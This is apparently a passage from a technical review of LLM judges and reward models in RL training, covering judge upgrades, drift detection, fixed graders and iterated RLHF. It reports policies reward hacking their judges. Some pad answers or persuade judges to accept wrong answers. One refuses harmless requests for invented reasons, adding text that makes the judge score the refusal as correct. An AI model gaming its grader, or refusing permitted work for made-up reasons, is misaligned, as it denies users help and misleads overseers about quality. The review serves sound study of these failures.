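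Changes in a judge's accuracy are no easier to predict than changes in its strictness. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 models. Each step from one model to the next was tested on three sets of paired answers with known preferences, for a total of 18 tests. After correction for the number of tests, only two improvements were reliable, both from the step between the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. That step raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, and also raised it on a sample from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. No MiniMax release changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points on any set.

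The test that Yang and colleagues used cannot show that the MiniMax upgrades left the judge's decisions unchanged, because it only compares how many pairs the old judge alone got right with how many the new judge alone got right. If each judge is right on 100 pairs that the other gets wrong, the test finds no difference, even though 200 verdicts have flipped. A policy trained on those pairs would be rewarded for a different answer in all 200.

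The same study gives some reason to expect that a better judge has fewer loopholes. When Yang and colleagues padded answers with generic, harmless text, this biased the verdict 54.7% of the time for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 13% of the time for the MiniMax models. Reversing the order of the two answers changed 32.0% of the smallest model's verdicts and 14.7% of those from MiniMax-M2.7, the newest release they tested. A policy that has learned to pad its answers would get less reward from the stronger judges, but probably still some.

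### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score with a simple model:

score = g(w · z + b)

Here z lists the judge's assessments of an output, such as its soundness and novelty, and w gives the weight the judge puts on each. The offset b raises or lowers every weighted total, and the function g converts that total into a number on the scoring scale, never giving a higher total a lower score.

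An upgrade that changes only b shifts the scale but keeps the outputs in the same order. Qwen's upgrade was mostly of this type. An upgrade that changes w can reverse the order. Suppose proposal A rates 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, while proposal B rates 5 and 8. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, A beats B by 6.8 to 5.9. If the weights are swapped, B wins by 7.1 to 5.2. Zhang and Yang interpret Gemma's upgrade as an order change, though they infer this from the pattern of scores because they can't observe the weights. If g becomes nearly flat, many different totals produce the same score and the judge loses resolution, as Mistral's did.

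Zhang and Yang did not train a policy, so their paper does not report how these changes would affect GRPO, which scores each answer relative to the others in its group. The effects described here are derived from the advantage formula. For example, suppose the old judge scores four answers in a group 6, 5, 4 and 3.

| Judge | Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 6, 5, 4, 3 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
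| New, origin moved up by 1 | 7, 6, 5, 4 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| New, order of first and third answers reversed | 4, 5, 6, 3 | −0.45, 0.45, 1.34, −1.34 |
| New, resolution lost | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The origin change has no effect on training. The order change moves the first answer from most encouraged to discouraged and the third from discouraged to most encouraged, but leaves the group's average score unchanged. An engineer who monitored only the average would therefore notice the origin change and miss the order change.

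An origin change does matter near the end of the scale. If the old judge gave four answers 10, 9, 8 and 7 out of 10 and the new one would add a point to each, the top score can't rise above 10, so the scores become 10, 10, 9 and 8. The advantages are then 0.90, 0.90, −0.30 and −1.51, and the policy can no longer learn that the first answer is better than the second. A more lenient judge is therefore a bigger problem late in training, when more answers are close to full marks.

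A partial loss of resolution may be worse than a complete one. Suppose each answer independently has a 93% chance of getting the usual score, as Mistral's share would suggest. About three quarters of groups of four would then have identical scores and contribute nothing to training. In a group of 64, the size *DeepSeekMath* used, this would happen less than 1% of the time. A typical group might have 60 answers at 7 and four at 6. Dividing by the small standard deviation gives those four an advantage of −3.87 each and the other 60 just 0.26. If the four low scores are noise, training strongly penalizes four answers for no reason. Real answers to one prompt are more alike than the proposals in the audit, so the true share of identical scores could be higher than 93%, but dividing by a small standard deviation would still amplify any noise.

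An origin change also does harm if a group contains scores from both versions. Mixing can create a preference among equal answers, as in the earlier example of a judge replaced partway through a group, and it can also erase a real difference between unequal ones. If the old judge scores the first two answers in the table and the more lenient judge scores the last two, the scores are 6, 5, 5 and 4. The second and third answers then both get an advantage of zero, although the second is better. This could happen without any decision by the training team if a hosted judge changes halfway through a batch.

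### Separating the judge's change from the policy's

The policy is supposed to change during training, so when the average reward rises after a judge upgrade, the team has to work out how much of the rise comes from better answers.

The cleanest method is to keep old outputs and score them with both versions of the judge. Suppose last week's outputs averaged 5.0 under the old judge, and this week's average 5.6 under the old judge and 6.4 under the new one. Of the 1.4-point rise, 0.6 comes from the policy and 0.8 from the judge. The 0.6 may still include tricks that the old judge missed, so it is an upper estimate of improvement if the policy has been exploiting that judge.

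This calculation requires the old judge, which may no longer be available. One provider withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4 between the Portuguese and English halves of Sunkavalli's study. A provider can also change a model without changing its name. Partly for this reason, *MOSS* (2026), which uses a language-model judge to monitor search and recommendation results, stores the judge's identity and average scores for every run. To detect a silent replacement, a team also needs an anchor set of fixed outputs with scores on file, because the stored identity would stay the same.

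A small anchor set can be enough to detect a change in the judge if both versions score the same items. Sunkavalli found that 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five upgrades at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point change between two versions of Claude Opus took about 100. A change can be detected without human grades, but deciding whether it is an improvement requires them.

Zhang and Yang propose a fuller check, to be run before a new judge version scores anything important. It uses about 200 judge calls on anchors to answer three questions in order.

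| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the judge stopped distinguishing between outputs? | More than half the scores are identical, or the separation of clean and flawed anchors is below 0.30 SD | Do not deploy the new judge |
| Has the order changed? | The versions agree with each other less than either agrees with itself on a repeat | Rescore the outputs with the new judge, or keep the old one |
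| Has only the origin moved? | The versions disagree on more than 10% of pass-or-fail decisions | Calibrate, by fitting a conversion from old scores to new ones on the anchors |

The researchers set these thresholds by convention and formalised them after they had seen much of the data, so the three open-weight upgrades don't test them. The GPT and DeepSeek pairs came later and are a fairer test. For both, the result of the check was a working judge and a recommendation to calibrate. On the GPT pair, calibration reduced pass-or-fail disagreement on the pool from 33% to 19%.

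That recommendation fits a system with a fixed pass mark better than it fits GRPO. The rule that Zhang and Yang had frozen for the GPT test covered collapse and pass-or-fail disagreement, but not whether the two versions ranked outputs in the same order. On the anchors, the rank correlation between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 was 0.85, below the 0.89 and 0.92 found when each version was compared with its own repeats. Applied literally, the full table would have led to rescoring at the question about order. Order matters for GRPO because a linear calibration leaves every advantage unchanged, and no order-preserving calibration can undo a reversal in ranking.

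GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so a team using it would also need an anchor set with several answers to each prompt, ideally of varied quality. Zhang and Yang used one text per proposal. They found that about 24 well-chosen anchors suffice for a working judge in the collapse and pass-or-fail checks, but detecting changes in how the judge ranks answers to the same prompt may take more.

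### Watching for a change while it happens

A hosted judge can change at any time, so checking it once before deployment is not enough. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) presents a test that runs continuously while a strong judge scores a product's outputs. The test is meant to determine whether a fall in scores comes from a worse product or a change in the judge.

The test starts from 200 anchors with fixed human labels. After every fifth product output, the current judge scores one randomly chosen anchor, and the difference between its score and the human label becomes a gap between 0 and 1. Before monitoring begins, the original judge scores all the anchors to establish a baseline gap. The test then keeps a running total, which starts at 1 and is multiplied after each anchor by

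1 + λ × (baseline gap − current gap)

where λ is the size of a bet that the judge has become harsher. A second total, with the sign reversed, bets that it has become more lenient. If the judge hasn't changed, the multiplier averages 1 and the total has no tendency to grow. A result known as Ville's inequality says that such a total has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100, however long the test runs. With five scoring criteria and two directions there are ten totals, so the chance that any of them ever reaches 100 in error is at most 10%.

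Suppose the scores have no noise, the baseline gap is 0.50, and a harsher judge lowers it to 0.45. With λ = 1, each anchor multiplies the total by 1.05, so the total passes 100 after 95 anchors, or 475 product outputs. A larger λ would reach 100 with fewer anchors, but noisy scores would then reduce the total more, so Li's test sets λ from earlier gaps.

A separate test of the same kind checks whether the product's scores have fallen. If only that test raises an alarm, the verdict is that the product got worse. If the anchor test also raises an alarm, either earlier or within a set waiting period afterwards, the verdict is that the judge changed.

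Li tried this on simulated streams of 1,200 outputs, taken from two public datasets, with a change at position 300. In one case, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with the more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. The test detected the change in all 60 runs on a set of assistant answers and in 50 of 60 on a set of summaries. No run misattributed the change to the product, but Li points out that this is partly a result of the design, since the product test reacts only to falling scores and a lenient judge raises them. In the harder case, Li kept the same model but told it to mark strictly. With a waiting period of 300 outputs, the verdict was right in 110 of 120 runs on the assistant answers and in all 120 on the summaries, where the scores fell further.

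Those results depended on having plenty of anchors. With only 50 anchors, one scored every twentieth output, and a waiting period of 50 outputs, the system wrongly attributed the change to the product in 98 of 120 runs on the assistant answers when the judge was made artificially harsher. The harsher judging had also affected the product scores, which raised the alarm long before the anchors could. Li describes it as standard practice to repeat a test at the 5% level on recent scores whenever a new one arrives. On the assistant answers, this method raised a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed, because each repetition is another chance for a false alarm.

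The delay would be tolerable in a training run. Detecting the strict prompt took a median of 370 outputs on the assistant answers, or about six GRPO groups of 64. The method requires one extra judge call for every five outputs. The verdict is less helpful, because Li's rule gives "judge" whenever both the judge and the product have changed, and in training the policy is always changing. The anchors would still show that the judge had changed, but the team would have to rescore saved outputs to find out how the policy had changed.

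### What the anchors leave out

The human labels on an anchor set may also change over time. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers to rate AI-generated research ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. Each researcher also rated one human-written idea both times, without being told it would be repeated. Between the two occasions, Zhang and colleagues tuned a language-model evaluator to the earlier ratings and used it to pick better ideas for the second.

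The newly picked ideas scored 0.29 points higher out of 10, but the repeated idea also rose, by 0.44 points. After Zhang and colleagues subtracted each person's change on the repeated idea, the gain became a loss of 0.16. They conclude that tuning to one set of ratings produced only a temporary improvement. The evidence doesn't firmly support this, since the corrected estimate could lie anywhere from −0.77 to 0.45, a range that includes the original gain. The 0.44-point rise isn't statistically significant either, so the study is better evidence that raters are inconsistent than that they drift. Its design is still worth copying. Anyone collecting fresh human labels to check a judge can include some old items to see whether the raters have changed.

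Old anchors have another weakness, which matters more for reward hacking. If a team collected them before training, they contain none of the tricks the policy has learned since, so two judge versions could agree on every anchor and still disagree sharply about the policy's latest answers. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) reports that judges trained on the responses of current models have trouble with those of newer models but cope fairly well with those of older ones. To see what an upgrade means for the policy, a team also needs to score a sample of the policy's recent outputs with both versions.

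All of these audits rescore existing texts without training a policy. They can show that an upgrade changes which answers earn the most reward, but not whether a policy then drops its tricks, finds new ones or becomes unstable. The closest any of them comes to optimisation is a side experiment by Zhang and Yang, in which a language model revised 40 proposals over six rounds using a judge's feedback. Fresh scores from the same judge rose by 0.30 SD. On judges from another family, the revisions did about as well as ones made without the feedback, and the data rule out a difference of 0.26 SD or more, so the researchers found no sign that the reviser had learned one judge's quirks. However, six rounds of rewriting is much lighter optimisation pressure than the 600 steps of weight updates behind the model in *OPD Before RL* that described its derivation instead of writing it.

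## Training runs in which the grader stays fixed

Runs with a fixed grader are the baseline for every method that changes the grader during training, because changing it is worthwhile only if it works better than leaving it alone. A fixed grader makes training simpler to run and easier to interpret. However, any loopholes in the grader stay open, so the policy has the whole run to find them.

### Why researchers freeze the grader

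Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning*, trained chemistry models on tasks that have an inverse, such as describing a molecule in words. The reward increases with the probability that a second copy of the model, given the description, assigns to the original molecule. The two copies start out identical and could have been trained together, but Kong and colleagues update only the one that writes the description, partly to save computation and partly "to stabilize the reward landscape".

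A fixed grader also applies the same standard throughout training, so a higher score always means that an answer did better by that standard. This makes it clearer which answers deserve credit. It also means that any rise in the average score on a given set of prompts, beyond noise, must come from the policy.

Settings that depend on the grader's scale also stay valid. Kong and colleagues give a bonus to outputs in a valid chemical format. They base its size on the lowest reward observed in preliminary training steps, so that an invalid output can't outscore a valid one. If a different grader gave much lower scores, the bonus would be too small.

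The same bonus closed a loophole without any change to the grader. When predicting a reaction's ingredients from its product, a policy can earn a good score by copying its input almost unchanged. With the bonus, 32.3% of the trained model's answers exactly matched the known ingredients, compared with 15.7% without it.

Even Kong and colleagues replace the grader in an iterative version of their method. After each full pass through the data, the two directions swap roles and the newly trained model becomes the next frozen grader, since they expect a better model to be a better judge. They stopped after four rounds because the gains were shrinking. A grader can therefore stay frozen within a round and be refreshed between rounds, and the disagreement is mostly about how long a round can safely last.

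### What long training does to a fixed judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores, which ranged from 0 to 9. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others generated written reasoning first. They trained the reasoning judges to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. They then froze each judge and used it to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

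Most policies eventually earned close to the maximum score from the judge that trained them, but the gold judge gave many of them lower scores. With every non-reasoning judge, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, the policy's gold score eventually fell while its training score stayed high. Larger judges delayed the decline and let the gold score peak higher, but neither a larger judge nor a KL penalty prevented the decline. With the main reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising.

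The table compares several of the judges. Agreement is measured on ordinary answers before any policy training, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policy's gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Falls |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Falls |
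| 4B, reasoning learned by imitation | 85.9 | Rises |
| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.3 | Rises |

Agreement on ordinary answers poorly predicted how training turned out. The judge with the highest agreement in the table failed, while a 4B judge with lower agreement appeared to succeed. Reasoning judges that had never imitated the gold judge's reasoning also failed, so reasoning alone was not enough.

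The policies that appeared to succeed were also reward hacking. Their gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from one of these policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, and found the same strategy in all of them. The policy refused harmless requests for invented reasons and added text designed to make the judge rate the refusal as correct. The gold judge scored these outputs highly, so a high gold score in this experiment did not prove quality.

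The strategy also worked on a judge that had no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 judged pairs of answers, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Describing a trick to the judge may not be enough to stop it. Liu and colleagues tried several rewrites of the gold judge's prompt aimed at this exact pattern, and the judge still missed it, but in *OPD Before RL* one added instruction roughly halved the hacked model's score.

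These results count against trying to rescue a run by upgrading its judge. If a team had replaced the 4B judge with gpt-oss-120b after 1,100 steps, the new scores would have been high, and the team might have concluded that the policy was performing well. A 500-step trial would not have revealed the problem at all.

### How quickly and how deeply a policy fools its judge

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics, using GRPO against frozen judges in 12 pairings. The problems had an answer key, but the judge didn't see it. The judge answered yes or no to whether a solution's final answer was correct, and the reward was a calibrated version of its confidence in "yes".

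Wang measured hacking by the wrong answers the judge accepts:

fooled fraction = (acceptance rate now − acceptance rate at the start) / (1 − acceptance rate at the start)

Both rates count only wrong answers, and an answer is accepted if it reaches the score that 80% of correct answers reached before training. With the 0.5B policy, the Qwen2.5-3B judge accepted 26.5% of wrong answers at the start and about 86% in steps 101 to 150. The fooled fraction is therefore 0.595 / 0.735, or about 0.81. Wang calls the average over those steps the plateau and uses it to measure the depth of the hacking. Onset is the step at which the fooled fraction first reaches a threshold and stays there for two consecutive measurements.

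The table gives the results for the 0.5B policy, which solved 33% of held-out problems before training. AUC, also measured before training, is the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The last row is a control run in which the answer key supplied the reward.

| Source of the reward | AUC | Step at which the fooled fraction reaches 0.3 | Depth | Problems solved after 150 steps |
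|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 13 | 0.99 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 14 | 0.98 | 9% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.76 | 19 | 0.83 | 11% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 17 | 0.85 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 17 | 0.82 | 25% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.84 | 23 | 0.67 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 49 | 0.37 | 33% |
| Answer key | – | – | – | 32% |

Across all 12 pairings, the rank correlation between AUC and depth was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. More accurate judges tended to be fooled less deeply, but the strength of the relationship is very uncertain. The correlation between AUC and onset was 0.51, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.92, so the data don't establish that more accurate judges are also fooled later. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the pairings as independent when many share a judge or a policy.

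None of the 12 pairings raised average held-out accuracy by more than 3.7 percentage points at any checkpoint. The judges limited the 1.5B policy's gains, since training on the answer key improved it by 5.4 points (interval 1.3 to 9.6). The 0.5B policy did not improve detectably even with the answer key, so the judges may not be the reason it failed to improve, although the weakest judge clearly caused its drop to 2%.

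Wang also tested a rival explanation, in which hacking depends on how far the judge is ahead of the policy. If that is right, a team has to keep upgrading the judge as the policy improves, whereas one upgrade keeps its value if hacking depends on the judge's own accuracy. In one comparison that Wang specified in advance, the pairing with the larger gap reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner, the opposite of what the gap explanation predicts. A second comparison also counted against the gap explanation. But 12 pairings were too few to separate the explanations statistically, and almost all the judges were at least as large as their policies.

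Wang's result for depth need not conflict with the finding by Liu and colleagues that agreement on ordinary answers predicted little, because the two studies covered different ranges. Wang's judges were untrained for the task and varied widely in accuracy, whereas the fine-tuned judges in the earlier table all had agreement scores between 86 and 90. A benchmark may be useful for ruling out bad judges but not for choosing between good ones. Wang's judges also gave verdicts without reasoning, and the runs had no KL penalty, so the speeds in the table may not apply to more careful set-ups.

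### When a fixed grader holds up

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, kept both the judge and the rubrics fixed during training and still saw gains on tests that did not involve the judge. They first rewrote vague prompts as specific scenarios. For each scenario, they wrote criteria stating what a good answer should contain, so the judge only has to check whether it is there. For example, a criterion might require the answer to explain that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonding. If it asked only for "a scientifically accurate explanation", the judge would have to decide what counts as accurate.

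The policy had 32 billion parameters, and the judge was Qwen3-235B. Accuracy on MuSR, a reasoning test, rose from 64.5% to 68.8%. MuSR is scored by exact match, so persuasive wording can't raise the score. Scores on tests of moral and legal reasoning, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, rose by 5.9 and 8.9 points. These are single runs, so some of the gain could be due to chance.

Other fixed graders did much worse than QUBRIC from the same starting point. When Zhang and colleagues trained the policy on Skywork-RM-V2, an existing reward model, the answers grew longer than the benchmarks allowed, and the score on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts fell from 71.0 to 25.8. Adding a length penalty raised the score to 71.4, compared with 76.5 for QUBRIC. Rubrics written for the original, vaguer prompts produced a score of 68.6, lower than before training.

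The 14B judge in the experiment by Liu and colleagues failed even with rubrics from the gold judge, so detailed rubrics do not guarantee success. The rewritten prompts, the much larger judge or the amount of training could explain the difference between the two studies, but neither study separates the effects of these factors.

A fixed rubric can also stop providing a training signal as the policy improves. Zhang and colleagues derive many criteria from what a teacher model's answer contains and the untrained policy's answer lacks, and they keep only prompts where the untrained policy's pass rate is between 20% and 50%. As the policy learns, more groups of answers are likely to meet every criterion. All the answers in such a group get the same reward, so they give GRPO no signal, even though the rubric is still as accurate as before.

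### Fixed judges and newer answers

A judge can lose accuracy even if no policy is exploiting it. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this on competition mathematics in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*. They sorted the models that wrote the answers into two groups. The weaker models, generally older or smaller, solved about 25% of the problems, and the stronger, newer models solved about 45%. They trained nine judges on the weaker group's answers, using three base models and three training methods. Each judge was given one right and one wrong answer from the same model and had to pick the right one.

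All nine judges were less accurate on the stronger group's answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. The rest of the experiment suggests that this wasn't simply because those answers are harder to judge. When Singh and colleagues trained the judges on the stronger answers instead, eight of the nine did better on those than on the weaker ones. This training also raised all nine judges' accuracy on the stronger answers, by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

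Training the old judge further recovered much of this gain. The table covers the judges trained with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a judge to prefer correct verdicts to incorrect ones. It shows how many points each judge scored below a judge trained only on answers from the stronger group, when both were tested on that group's answers.

| Base model | Old judge | Old judge after continued training |
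|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| Ministral-8B | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-24B | 4.4 | 0.7 |

Replacing an old judge with one trained on the stronger answers changed accuracy on the weaker answers by between −3.3 and +2.1 points. Testing the new judge only on old anchors could therefore hide the benefit of the update.

Singh and colleagues found that new questions reduced judges' accuracy more than new models did. Of the 18 judges they tested, 17 were less accurate on questions that were not in their training data, by as much as 10.2 points. A fixed judge may therefore lose more accuracy when the training team changes the prompts than when the policy improves.

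None of the models that wrote these answers had trained against the judges. A judge's accuracy could fall much further on answers from a policy that had. In Wang's runs, the share of the 0.5B policy's wrong answers that the Qwen2.5-3B judge accepted more than tripled after 150 steps.

### Would a different judge have trained a different policy?

In Wang's experiment, the same starting policy ended anywhere from 2% to 33% accurate depending on its judge. The judge's size alone didn't determine the outcome, since the depth of hacking ranged from 0.37 to 0.85 among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

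Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, compared judges for safety training. Jev is a commercial judge that returns the probability that an answer is harmful, and the reward on harmful prompts was 1 minus that probability. Their main concern was confident misses, which are harmful answers that Jev rates as safe with at least 93% confidence. Qwen3Guard, a separate model that did not affect the reward, classified which answers were harmful.

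They tracked both the number of confident misses and their share of the remaining harmful answers. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are harmful at the start and Jev confidently passes 2 of them. If training reduces the harmful answers to 4 and Jev confidently passes 1, the policy is safer and the number of confident misses has halved, but their share of the harmful answers has risen from 10% to 25%.

That is roughly what happened when Jev's probability was the reward. The rate of confident misses fell in all 11 runs, and the drop was statistically significant in 7, while their share rose in most. Lee and colleagues then replaced Jev with WildGuard, an open classifier, and kept the form of the reward the same. Confident misses rose significantly in one of the two runs, but only when measured with a second reference model. When they kept Jev but reduced its probability to a yes-or-no reward, confident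 misses rose significantly in both runs. How a team converts a judge's output into a reward may matter as much as which judge it picks, but two runs per condition are too few to establish that.

The study used two versions of Jev, but it can't isolate the effect of the upgrade on training because the Llama policies trained with version 1.13.0 and the Qwen policies with version 1.14.0. On saved answers, the versions agreed at least 98.2% of the time, and on one dataset the new version had 29 confident misses and the old one had 30. Lee and colleagues still recommend repeating the offline checks after every update, confirming that the confidence threshold works, and measuring confident misses again in new training runs. If a different model replaces the judge, they recommend restarting the whole validation, including a human audit.

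How well a new judge would catch the old one's exploits seems to vary. Wang gave Llama-3.2-3B wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen2.5 judges. Llama gave little or no extra credit to answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge, with fooled fractions of 0.05 and −0.18. For answers that had fooled the two stronger judges, the fractions were between 0.07 and 0.36. Safety judges share more errors. Of Jev's 30 confident misses, WildGuard also missed 16 and Llama-Guard-3 missed 15, compared with about 3 expected for Llama-Guard-3 if its errors were independent of Jev's. Human reviewers confirmed 10 harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed late in training, and no language-model judge, including frontier models, caught more than one of them. Together with the strategy that fooled GPT-4.1, these results suggest that changing judges removes the most exploits when the old judge was weak.

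All of this evidence comes from separate runs or saved answers, and changing the judge in the middle of a run could have different effects. A judge introduced at step 600 scores a policy that has already trained on the old reward for 600 steps. If that policy uses the same trick in all eight of its answers to a prompt, a judge that detects the trick may give all eight the same low score. GRPO then has no better answer to reinforce. A policy trained with the new judge from the start might never have come to use the trick in every answer.

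A successful switch may not help for long either. In Wang's runs, the 0.5B policy took 13 to 49 steps to bring a fresh judge's fooled fraction to 0.3. A policy that already writes persuasive wrong answers might need fewer steps.

Measuring the effect of switching judges partway through training would require three runs from the same starting model: one with only the old judge, one with only the new judge, and one that switches between them. It would also require a measure of quality independent of both judges, preferably an answer key or human ratings, given how easily the gold judge was fooled. Liu and colleagues, Wang, and Lee and colleagues all kept the same judge throughout each run.

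## Retraining the reward model in rounds

A fixed reward model is not trained on the answers that exploit it. Refreshing it adds those answers to its training data, so the next version can score them correctly. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how well this works over several rounds and which ways of refreshing work best. Overoptimisation means the policy's reward keeps rising while its gold score falls.

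### One round, step by step

1. The latest policy writes two answers to each prompt in a set.
2. A labeller picks the better answer in each pair.
3. The team trains a reward model on these comparisons, with or without those from earlier rounds.
4. The policy trains against the new reward model, then writes the answers for the next round.

Suppose the first reward model overrates long answers, so the policy learns to pad. If some pairs in the second round contain a padded answer and a concise one, labellers who choose the concise answer give the new reward model the comparison that the old one lacked. But if the policy pads every answer equally, the new pairs contain no information about padding. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) points out that the usual procedure relies on the policy's randomness to produce varied answers. A refresh therefore works best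 while the policy still sometimes answers without exploiting the old reward model's error.

The team also has to decide how long to train the policy between refreshes. According to the survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), very short rounds waste information in the labels, while very long ones take the policy to answers that the reward model scores unreliably. The survey suggests tracking how far the policy has moved from its starting point, or how much several reward models disagree about its answers.

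### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Wolf and colleagues adapted a single-round set-up from *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023). A reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, served as the labeller and supplied the gold score. The policy had 410 million parameters. The reward models used to train it had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs, far too few to copy the labeller perfectly.

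In each round, the labeller compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. The reward model started from the same base model every time and made five passes over its data. The policy then trained for 6,000 steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a predecessor of GRPO. Every 300 steps, Wolf and colleagues scored the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions with both the current reward model and the gold one. They ran four rounds with eight random seeds for each configuration, except one with four seeds.

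In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model still had a positive gold score at that distance, whichever labels the team had kept. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed with each round, mostly in the first three. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round in every configuration.

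Average scores can hide errors on the highest-scoring answers, which matter most because training pushes the policy towards them. Wolf and colleagues so also compared the full distributions of scores, after rescaling both reward models' scores to the same mean and spread. In every round, the two distributions moved closer together at first, then apart again as the policy left the region covered by the training data. The refreshed reward models were accurate over a wider range than the first one, but that range was still limited.

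The penalty on that distance had a coefficient of only 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 lowered the policy's reward by just 0.02 points. In the single-round experiments by Coste and colleagues, a policy training on one reward model needed a coefficient 2,000 times as large (0.2) to avoid overoptimisation, and a penalty that strong noticeably reduced its performance. Wolf and colleagues therefore tested refreshing with almost no other protection against overoptimisation. With a stronger penalty, the first round would probably have gone less badly, leaving less for later rounds to repair.

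### Keeping the old labels

By the fourth round, a team has four sets of labels. Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of using them, restarting the policy from the original model each time.

| Labels used in round four | Number of pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 1,000 | Much better than round one |
| A sample from all rounds | 1,000 | Slightly better than the latest round only |
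| All rounds | 4,000 | Best, especially at KL divergences of 50 to 200 |

The first row is the clearest evidence that refreshing helps. Round one also used 1,000 pairs, so the improvement must be due to the source of the answers, not extra data. Mixing in older answers without increasing the total added only a little, so the larger advantage of keeping everything seems to come mostly from having four times as many labels.

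Wolf and colleagues did not run a comparison with 4,000 labels collected at the start, all on the original policy's answers, which would show how much of the total gain depends on working in rounds. They did find that the three methods already ranked in the same order in the second round, so the ranking does not depend on a late fluctuation.

Keeping all the labelled answers from earlier rounds makes reward-model training take longer each round. Training on only a sample of them is faster but saves no labelling, because the team has already paid for the labels. Keeping the older answers also preserves examples of tricks the policy no longer uses.

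Another way to preserve what earlier rounds taught is to keep the old reward models and combine them. Wolf and colleagues tried using the average score, using the lowest score, and averaging the models' weights to make a single model. Suppose the first-round model gives a padded answer 10 and a good answer 6, while the second-round model gives them 4 and 7. The padded answer has the higher average, 7 to 6.5, but the good answer wins 6 to 4 if the lowest score is used.

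With the 70-million-parameter reward models, none of these combinations clearly beat using the newest model alone. With 160 million parameters, using the average or the lowest score worked nearly as well by round four as keeping all the labels. Coste and colleagues had found larger benefits from combining models in a single round, but their models were all trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds. Combining models from different rounds includes an old model whose training data did not cover the later tricks. Its errors affect the average, and when the lowest score is used, it can still give low final scores to good answers of a kind it never learned to recognise.

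### Where the policy restarts

The third choice concerns the policy itself. Wolf and colleagues compared restarting from the original policy, which had learned from example answers but had no reinforcement learning, with continuing from the policy that the previous round produced. A compromise blended the weights of the two:

new start = (1 − η) × previous start + η × previously trained policy

With η = 0.5, a weight that began at 0 and moved to 1 in training would start the next round at 0.5. If training then moved it to 1.3, it would start the following round at 0.9. Blending keeps part of each round's progress and part of any damage.

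Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable method. Policies that continued from the previous round exploited the reward model again in round two and never recovered, with an average gold score that did not rise above zero in rounds three and four, even though the reward model was refreshed throughout. Policies that restarted improved in every round with the same method of sampling labels. Blending also improved the average from round to round, but the seeds that had gone furthest wrong did not recover.

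Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. If 5% of the answers avoid a trick, about 96% of GRPO groups of 64 will contain at least one that does, but if only 0.1% avoid it, about 6% of groups will. In the other 94%, there is no better answer to reinforce, even if the grader is perfectly accurate. PPO has the same problem because it also learns only from sampled answers.

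This is why switching to a better grader does not by itself remove the bad habits a policy learned under a worse one. A KL penalty measured from the carried-over policy can make those habits harder to remove because it pulls the policy back towards them, although the penalty in this experiment was too weak to have much effect.

The experiment doesn't fully separate the two causes of failure. A policy whose outputs vary little also gives the labeller uninformative pairs, so the refreshed reward models in the carried-over runs may have been worse than those in the restarted runs. *Open Problems* likewise describes how a reward model's errors become hard to correct once the policy stops producing diverse alternatives. Training both kinds of policy on one shared reward model would show how much of the failure is due to the policy alone.

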